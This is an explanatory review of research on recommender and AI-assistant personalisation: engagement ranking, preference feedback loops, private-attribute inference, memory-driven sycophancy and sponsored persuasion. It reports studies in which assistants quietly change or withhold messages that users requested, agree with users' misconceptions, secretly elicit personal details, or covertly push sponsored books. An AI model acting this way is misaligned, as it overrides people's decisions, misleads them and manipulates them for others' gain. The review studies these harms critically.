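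In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order and said for each one whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from users' decisions about whom to follow.

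Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when posts were ranked by engagement than when they were in chronological order. But when the researchers asked users what they wanted to see, the ranked posts scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones overall, and the ranked political posts scored 0.18 lower. The ranked posts also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24).

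The clear conflict between what kept people on the site and what they said they wanted was over politics, so engagement ranking didn't serve people worse in every area.

Milli and colleagues then sorted each user's roughly 20 posts by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. These posts were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ones Twitter had picked. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Giving people what they say they want could therefore strengthen their existing political views.

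This drawback may be partly fixable. When several posts had the same score, choosing the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without showing users more posts from their own side. The pool of posts was also very small, and Twitter had picked about half of it for engagement, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side.

A newer audit suggests that some kinds of behaviour reveal people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users about values such as caring and tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. On average, users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted.

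Users' likes and reposts also matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to posts they disagree with. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. The reply figures are uncertain because the data on users' own behaviour covered only 961 actions by 149 people, few of them replies. But they suggest that a recommender should treat an angry reply differently from a deliberate decision to follow someone.

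### Which signal language models follow

Ellis and Huang gave language models both the earlier choices of people in their lottery experiment and those people's written instructions about what they wanted. The two led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

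The choices gave better predictions for 46 percent of participants and the instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Participants couldn't reliably tell which source would work better for them. When the researchers let them pick one for an AI agent to use, only 56 percent of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when a user changes direction. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing a past decision to remove an employee called Alex, then asked for a message that contradicted the position they had developed. For example, an executive who had defended the removal throughout asked for an email offering Alex the job back.

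GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4, and the other four models in 26 to 44. Without the earlier conversation, all five models that Yang retested, including Claude, wrote the message every time, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance. More than a third of the messages contained changes that the user hadn't requested, such as an added apology.

In another scenario, a founder decided against taking a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out the decision. The model withheld the email in 45 replies, and in the other 36 it wrote one that turned the decision into a pause or a delay.

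People may not notice when an assistant changes what they asked for. Yang had 60 participants ask a scripted assistant for a letter cancelling an investment, and it gave them one that only suspended the investment. Three quarters sent the letter, including 11 people who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel.

These histories contained conversations rather than purchases, so the conflict was between old and new statements. An adviser who questions a sudden reversal may also be helping the user. Quietly changing the decision is much harder to defend, and a model can express doubts in other ways. GPT-5.5 wrote every message about Alex and, when the executive asked, gave its opinion based on the earlier discussion.

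Developers can also train a model to weigh past behaviour and stated wants differently. *When History Misleads* (2026) cites earlier work that trained language-model recommenders to follow a stated intention when it conflicts with past preferences. Its own method measures the effect of deleting single events from a user's history and uses the results to set training targets for each request. The model still receives the full history, so it can learn when an old choice matters.

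### The case for trusting choices

People's past choices can be a better guide to their preferences than what they say, partly because preferences are hard to put into words. Ellis and Huang had Claude describe each participant's preferences from the 13 choices the participant had made. Predictions from Claude's descriptions were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people's own instructions. Claude's descriptions were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239. Descriptions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own, so writing a good description takes some skill as well as more words.

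Broad statements about what people want are especially uninformative. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings of 29,347 chatbot responses by 1,396 people who had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that others thought were strong on it, but their priorities didn't predict how they reacted to measurable features of a response, such as its length. Specific complaints were more useful. People who asked for shorter answers in one conversation gave less credit for length in other conversations.

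Stated interests can also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests 698 news readers listed with what they clicked on. For 77 percent of readers, the list included their most-read category. But the average overlap between listed and most-read categories was only 0.23, where 1 means the two sets are identical. A recommender that used only the list would have missed much of what these people read.

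What people say they want may be idealised. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The posts may have exploited their impulses, or the participants may have described the readers they would like to be. The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people without one. Stated wishes can also be unstable. Investors who were asked the same question about risk two years apart gave different answers.

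A stated wish, even a sincere and stable one, doesn't necessarily justify an adviser in overriding a person's choice. Someone who watches silly videos after work may enjoy them and have no regrets. Treating every indulgence as a mistake is paternalistic, and the adviser can't observe what the person would want on reflection.

One way to respect both signals is to point out a possible conflict and let the person decide. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that does this for YouTube's short videos. If a user watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest adding a preference to avoid such clips. In a ten-day study with 15 people, users of the extension wanted to see 49 percent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20 percent for people who had to update their preferences and start each adjustment themselves. The researchers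 attribute the difference largely to the extension adjusting feeds automatically, so the result doesn't show how much pointing out conflicts helped.

Better questions can also help people say more precisely what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed people about details and borderline cases before building a feed for them. Forty-eight percent of participants preferred this feed, and 29 percent preferred one built without the interview.

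### When recommendations shape the next record

A record of choices also depends on earlier recommendations, because people can choose only from the options they see. In the flight example, the traveller may care about either price or time. If the adviser guesses that price matters most and shows only cheap, slow flights, the traveller will book one either way, so the booking isn't evidence of which they care about. But an adviser that looks only at the bookings, and assumes that fast flights were available, would become surer with each booking that the traveller cares about price, and would have even less reason to show a fast flight.

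Keeping a list of the options the person rejected or never saw would prevent this error. The adviser would also need to offer a fast flight occasionally to test its guess.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that a similar loop operates on X. If people reply to posts that offend their values, the ranking may show them more such posts, which attract more replies. Their data fit this explanation, but they haven't tested whether the replies cause the ranking to show more of these posts.

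Recommendations may also change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why a system might learn to do this without anyone intending it. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement can therefore get more of it by moving users towards those tastes.

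The simulated users' preferences drifted towards whatever they expected to be shown. The table compares a short-term recommender, which maximises engagement at each step, with two long-term ones. It shows the value of the items users chose under three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

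| Preferences used to value the items | Short-term | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had no value under their original preferences. Judged only by their recent choices, they would have seemed satisfied. The penalty steered the system towards items that also scored well on the other two sets of preferences. This reduced engagement somewhat but kept users much closer to their original preferences.

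Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the system would do better by changing users' preferences, so it shows that such manipulation is possible but not that it is common. It's also hard to say which changes are bad, since people's tastes develop naturally and a system that kept them fixed would also do harm. Random recommendations only roughly approximate what would have happened without the system.

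Other simulations suggest that the effects depend on the recommender. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), one common method made users' purchases steadily more alike over 24 rounds, while another kept them about as varied as before.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a slower loop, in which developers train language models on people's preferences and the models' answers then influence the preferences used in later training. A record of past choices in the prompt can create a loop without retraining, because each accepted recommendation becomes evidence for the next one.

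Evidence that ranking has lasting effects on real people is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over up to three months. But that experiment couldn't measure how people change what they post when a ranking rewards certain content. Over time, a ranking also influences which accounts people follow, so even a chronological feed partly reflects the ranking's earlier recommendations.

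## What models infer from a user's record, and how that can harm the user

A record that shows a model what someone likes can also reveal things the person never meant to share. A customer who buys disposal containers for needles may have diabetes or live with someone who does. If the record shows a user's opinions, a model may repeat them back instead of giving honest advice, and a company may use what it has learned to sell the user something. Researchers have tested how well models can do these things, mostly with invented users or small groups of volunteers. They know much less about how often ordinary users are harmed.

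### Private facts in ordinary purchases and posts

In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 US customers who had also answered questions about themselves. They noted only which of 1,619 product categories each customer had ever bought from, then trained a simple statistical model, not a language model, to guess personal attributes from this list.

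The score is the chance that the model rates a customer who has an attribute as more likely to have it than a customer who doesn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. The model scored about 90 percent for gender, 73 percent for smoking cigarettes and 61 percent for diabetes. The health questions covered everyone in the household, which made the results less precise. The diabetes score rose to 82 percent among customers who lived alone and didn't share their account.

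Even so, a guess about one person would often be wrong. Suppose 12 percent of customers have diabetes, and a model flags 75 percent of them and 25 percent of everyone else, which is roughly what a score of 82 percent allows. Out of 1,000 customers, the model would flag 90 with diabetes and 220 without it. If an insurer acted on these flags, 71 percent of the people it singled out would not have diabetes.

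Language models make such guesses easier, because nobody has to train a new model for each attribute. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine models could infer eight attributes, such as age, location and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' labels 85.5 percent of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

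That accuracy doesn't apply to every user, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and counted only attributes they were fairly sure of. In that sample, GPT-4 could find nearly as much as a careful human reader, at about a hundredth of the cost.

Language models can infer people's politics from posts about other subjects. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from posts on general topics. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.61 with a Reddit user's posts from a single forum, and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses across the user's forums. Posts about religion or health revealed more about people's politics than posts about music or sport.

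The Reddit users were popular members of two partisan forums, so people with weaker political views would probably be harder to classify. On a debating site where users had stated their party, the same method scored only 0.69.

Income seems harder to infer. In the Reddit study, GPT-4 got it right 62.5 percent of the time, a figure based on about 40 people. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues trained a model on the Likes and posts of 2,623 Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of up to 0.43 with their actual incomes, which means they explained up to about 18 percent of the variation. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a language model estimated people's ages well from the ads they had seen, but both the model and human judges struggled with income.

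In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chats. The participants rated 215 inferences. They had picked about half of these themselves, and the researchers' tool selected the rest as especially sensitive. Participants considered 77 percent of the inferences accurate. They were mostly curious, and their average comfort rating was 4 out of 5.

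But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences were wrong. For example, one participant had pasted in a job advert, and the model mistook a detail in it for a fact about that person. Others were correct but revealed something the participant wanted to keep private, such as gender identity or unpublished research. People willing to upload their chat histories for a study may be more relaxed about privacy than most people.

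Language models can infer private facts, and some of these inferences make people uncomfortable, but none of these studies tracked whether anyone lost a job or paid more for insurance as a result. An assistant could also reveal a private fact by accident. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this by having assistants write routine messages for users whose records contain sensitive details. For instance, an email asking to move a meeting might unnecessarily hint at the user's pregnancy.

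### Memory profiles and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. A user's record could make this worse by showing the model what the user would like to hear.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" All ten came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A model counted as sycophantic if its answer didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

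The models answered with no record, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile (a summary of the student drawn from those conversations). The table shows how often each model was sycophantic with no record and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of record.

| Model | No record | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
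| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |

The profiles contained only information already in the conversations, yet they had a much larger effect on three of the models. One likely reason is that the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer. Part of the conversations' effect may also be unrelated to what they reveal about the user. When the researchers replaced the conversations with unrelated text of the same length, Llama's rate still rose by 15 points and Gemini's by 9.

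Kelley and Riedl (2026) used the same Reddit forum in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* and got a different result. They gave nine models an invented user's age, education, personality and similar traits, without telling the models how to use them. The models became more sympathetic and more hesitant, but no more likely to excuse the user's behaviour. This supports the idea that the instruction to personalise mattered in Jain and colleagues' study, although the two studies also used different models and profiles.

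The profile's effect also depended on the model's role. When giving personal advice, models with the profile were more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem, and when debating a user, they were more open to the user's position.

The broadest test, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), covers 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a doubtful claim, and counted only unwarranted agreement. Placing the user's profile just before the message increased unwarranted agreement in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

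Giving the model a different user's profile made little difference, so the increase came from the match between the profile and the message, not just from the extra text. The increase was smaller when a long conversation about science came between the profile and the message. The researchers wrote the messages to tempt models into agreeing, so these figures can be used to compare models and prompts, but they don't measure how often models wrongly agree with users in everyday use.

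The evidence suggests that a profile usually makes a model somewhat more agreeable, but GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed, at least in the tests run on them.

### Memories that preserve a mistake

Agreement does more damage when the record contains a false belief. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. Three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, saved short notes from each conversation. The researchers gave these notes to a model and asked it a question it would get wrong if it relied on the misconception. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy.

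| What GPT-5.2 saw before the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| The full conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |

With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2 did little better than guessing on the moral questions, which each had two possible answers. These questions came from a collection that left out controversial norms, so adopting the user's wrong answers is hard to defend as respect for their moral views. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similarly affected. Of the moral questions it had answered correctly with no history, it switched to the user's wrong answer on 1.6 percent when given the full conversation and 40.2 percent when given Mem0's notes.

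The notes did more harm than the full conversation because they tended to include the user's claim but leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the misconception or argued against it. But if the user then accepted the correction, the rate of switching on moral questions fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent.

When the user had been right, the same notes led models to correct 72 to 87 percent of their initial wrong answers to moral questions and 38 to 43 percent of those to science questions. A memory system therefore makes a model rely more on the user's beliefs, whether they are right or wrong.

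*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found a larger loss on factual questions, where placing a misleading memory before the question reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1 to 40.2 percent. But Kelley and Riedl's profiles, which described the user's background and personality instead of their beliefs, didn't consistently make models give in on factual questions. The danger to accuracy seems to come mainly from storing the user's mistakes, rather than their background or personality.

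Models can also overuse harmless memories. *OP-Bench* (2026) calls this over-personalisation, which includes bringing up irrelevant details, repeating the same details, and sycophancy. GPT-4o mini scored 83.1 without a memory, 56.0 with a simple system that looks up past text, and 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate system. Some drop was inevitable because a model without a memory has little to overuse. The difference between the two memory systems is more informative, because it suggests that richer profiles can make the problem worse.

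### Persuasion by a model that knows the user

A company can also use a record to change what the user believes or buys. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and GPT-4, received personal information about the person they were debating.

When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.7 percent higher than when they debated another person. For example, a 50 percent probability would rise to nearly 65 percent. Without the information, the odds were 21.3 percent higher with GPT-4, a difference that could have been due to chance. Having the information did not clearly help human debaters.

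This suggests that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive, but doesn't prove it. Both figures compare GPT-4 with people, and the fact that only one is statistically significant doesn't show that the two effects differ.

The best evidence on shopping comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chat assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a reader who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

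The detection score in the table is what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the assistant's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
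| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting a book first in the list had little effect, so people were responding to what the assistant said about it. The warning and labels helped them spot the promotion but didn't significantly reduce its effect.

It is less clear that the readers were worse off. When the researchers offered them $1 in place of their book, between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups kept theirs. But a choice between a book and a dollar is a rough measure, and wouldn't show whether someone would have enjoyed another book much more.

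The experiment also didn't test the effect of a record. The assistant could respond to what readers told it, but it had the same amount of prior information about every group. A study could test whether a record makes the assistant more persuasive by giving it purchase histories for some customers but not others. It might, because people's past choices can reflect impulses they would rather not act on, and a seller could target those.

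### Charging each customer what they would pay

A seller that can estimate how much each customer values a product can charge customers different prices. Suppose one traveller values a flight at $260 and another at $400, and carrying an extra passenger costs the airline nothing. If both must pay the same price, the airline earns most by charging $260, which leaves the second traveller $140 better off. If it could set a price for each traveller, it could charge the second nearly $400 and take almost all of that gain.

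Personal prices don't hurt everyone. If the first traveller valued the flight at only $150, the best single price would be $400, and that traveller would stay at home. A personal price just below $150 would let them fly.

This is economic reasoning, not an experimental result. Salvi and colleagues tested which books people chose, so their study provides no evidence on how much a seller could charge each person. A seller using a language model would also need reliable estimates of what people will pay, and the models that valued hotel rooms and flights gave contradictory amounts. A large retailer could avoid this problem by learning from how its customers respond to real prices.

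### What assistants remember

Many current assistants keep a record without being asked. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's web browser can also remember habits, such as where a user finds dinner recipes or shops for tea. Jain and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google's Gemini could use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app used activity on Facebook and Instagram.

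With memory, users don't have to repeat their dietary needs each time they look for a restaurant, and they can pick up a project where they left off. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study compared seeing the inferences to reading a journal, because they revealed patterns the participant hadn't noticed. A record can also improve advice, as it did for simulated investors after only a few choices.

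ChatGPT lets users read a summary of what it remembers, correct the summary, delete saved memories or turn memory off. They can also start a temporary chat that neither uses nor creates memories. When an answer draws on personal information, ChatGPT may list the sources below it.

These controls are useful but incomplete. The summary can leave things out, and the list of sources may not include everything that affected an answer. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete it from its source. Deleting a chat may leave behind a memory saved from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact completely has to delete the memory, the original chat and any other copies. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and memories to improve its models unless the user opts out.

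### Which safeguards address which harm

Showing users their profile is a good way to catch errors, such as the mistaken inference from the job advert. It might also make accurate inferences less upsetting. Monteiro and colleagues' participants gave an average comfort rating of 1.7 to inferences that were intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 to those that were intrusive but expected. These ratings don't prove that showing people a profile in advance would make them more comfortable. Showing them the profile also wouldn't stop a company from using an accurate one against them.

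An assistant can avoid acting on a wrong guess by asking the user. One clarifying question greatly improved financial advice when a client's answer had changed. An assistant could also check whether a user still holds a belief before saving it, since Bensal and colleagues' memory systems did far less harm once the user had accepted a correction.

But asking questions also collects more data. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that secretly tried to learn users' location, age and sex through friendly conversation. It guessed correctly 59 percent of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) raises a related concern, that a shopping assistant's choice of questions could influence what people buy. For example, the assistant might never ask about a need that would rule out the sponsored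 product.

Limits on how companies use the data address exploitation more directly, and they also fit what people want. Participants in a study by Monteiro and colleagues rated their comfort on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave 3.8 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it and 2.3 when outside apps acted on it.

Such limits would have to cover inferences as well as the facts a user states. When Staab and colleagues removed every place name that a standard anonymising tool could find, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 percent to about 55 percent. The model could often infer location from local slang and habits alone. *Beyond PII* (2025) also found that removing explicit details did little to prevent this kind of inference.

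Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an assistant could protect accuracy by leaving the profile out when a question has a factual answer. Bensal and colleagues tested two changes to one memory system. One kept the assistant's replies as well, and the other stored a summary of the whole conversation instead of isolated notes. Both changes reduced sycophancy substantially without making the system worse at remembering facts.

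Persuasion needs a stricter rule, because labels did little to counter it in the book experiment. A company could forbid sponsors from influencing what the assistant says about a product, and limit them to a separate, clearly marked space. Placing sponsored books first in the list had only a small effect, which suggests that sponsors limited in this way would have little influence on what people choose.
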